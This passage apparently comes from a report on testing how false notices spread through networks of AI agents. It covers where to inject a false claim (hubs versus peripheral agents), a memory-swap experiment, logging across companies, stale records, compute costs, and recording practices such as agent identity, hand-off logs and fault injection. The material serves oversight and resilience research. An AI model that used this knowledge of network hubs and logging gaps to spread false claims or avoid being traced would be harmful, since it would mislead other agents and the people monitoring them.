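For a false notice, the hubs are the agents with the most readers, whatever their total number of links. The operator should first compare starting the notice from equal numbers of hubs, randomly chosen agents and agents at the edge of the network. Because hubs have more readers, a second comparison should give each group the same share of all readers. If the results still differed, that would mean something besides the number of readers matters, such as a position between communities.

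Replacing a hub with a faulty agent can also change the network. In one test by Alisch and colleagues, two active agents exchanged memories and conversation histories but kept their personas and accounts. In the unchanged version of the world, one account received 574 messages from its regular partner over the next day. After the exchange, it received none, and the partner sent 30 messages to the other account, which now had the first agent's memory. This was a single case, but it suggests that a new agent in a hub's account might not keep the hub's contacts. It would be safer to leave the agent's memory in place and add only the false notice.

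### Access, change and cost

Few outsiders can get the records that such a test needs. METR could study the message board because OpenAI gave it about 1,300 full transcripts and a copy of the board, but OpenAI withheld some quantitative details from the published report. The investigators spent six days on the company's premises and used about $400,000 of model calls. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time.

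No single company can record the whole network if its agents deal with those of other companies. Suppose companies that run 30% of all agents pool their logs, and links form without regard to company. The pooled logs would cover both ends of 9% of links and at least one end of 51%. A log from one end is enough to draw a link if it identifies the other agent, but it does not show whether that agent repeated a false claim to anyone else.

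Records also go out of date. On OpenAI's message board, the leading coordinator's share of assignments fell by about three-quarters in two days, so a test based on the first day would have given that coordinator too much weight. Reid and colleagues note that agents adapt to one another and to their shared environment, so results from before deployment are less reliable afterwards. Running the test on records from several days would at least show whether its conclusions depend on the date.

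Live runs capture this kind of adaptation, but they take a lot of computing power. Alisch and colleagues used 32 H100 processors to run their worlds and the accompanying tests, though each world had only 50 agents. They chose models they could run themselves because companies can update a commercial model without notice, which would make later runs differ from earlier ones for no visible reason.

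Using stored probabilities takes much less computation and may be accurate enough for some questions. Zhang and Krishnamurthy trained a small model on their agents' decisions and used it in an equation that predicts how much each type of agent will communicate. For two pairs of models, the average errors were about 10% and 11% of the measured values. The equation predicts only totals for each type, so it cannot show which individual agents will become hubs. Stored responses also leave out anything the measurements did not vary, such as the partner's identity. A practical compromise is to run many comparisons with stored responses, then repeat a few live, including those where the choice of network appears to matter most.

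### What guidance suggests recording

Reid and colleagues wrote their report for the Australian government's industry department. It offers organizations a range of measures to consider and does not prescribe any of them. Several would supply data for the test:

- *Identity:* a lasting identifier for each running copy of an agent, linked to a person who is accountable for it.
- *Hand-offs:* a readable record of the sender, the receiver, the task, its objective and the relevant context.
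- *Interaction graph:* a view of how information moves between agents.
- *Fault injection:* deliberate failures, such as missing agents, corrupted results or delayed replies, to see whether the system contains them, amplifies them or recovers.

Identifying each copy of a model is essential. If OpenAI's logs had named only the model, the 1,200 agents on the message board would have appeared as two nodes. Names that agents give themselves are unreliable. One agent on the board accidentally impersonated another, and by 13 July at least 19 had published cryptographic keys so that others could check who wrote their messages.

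To test shared dependencies as well, an operator would need records of which model version, tools and host each agent was using at the time. An organization can require these records for all its own agents. Companies that share a platform could agree by contract to keep them, but on the open internet there may be nobody with the authority to require them.

Companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in 2026 rarely connected agents on purpose. When they did, one agent typically passed a request to a specialist agent, and often only one agent was active at a time. A record of these hand-offs would cover nearly all of such a network. But agents working for different employees could also interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and an operator would find those links only by recording which agents read and changed each item.
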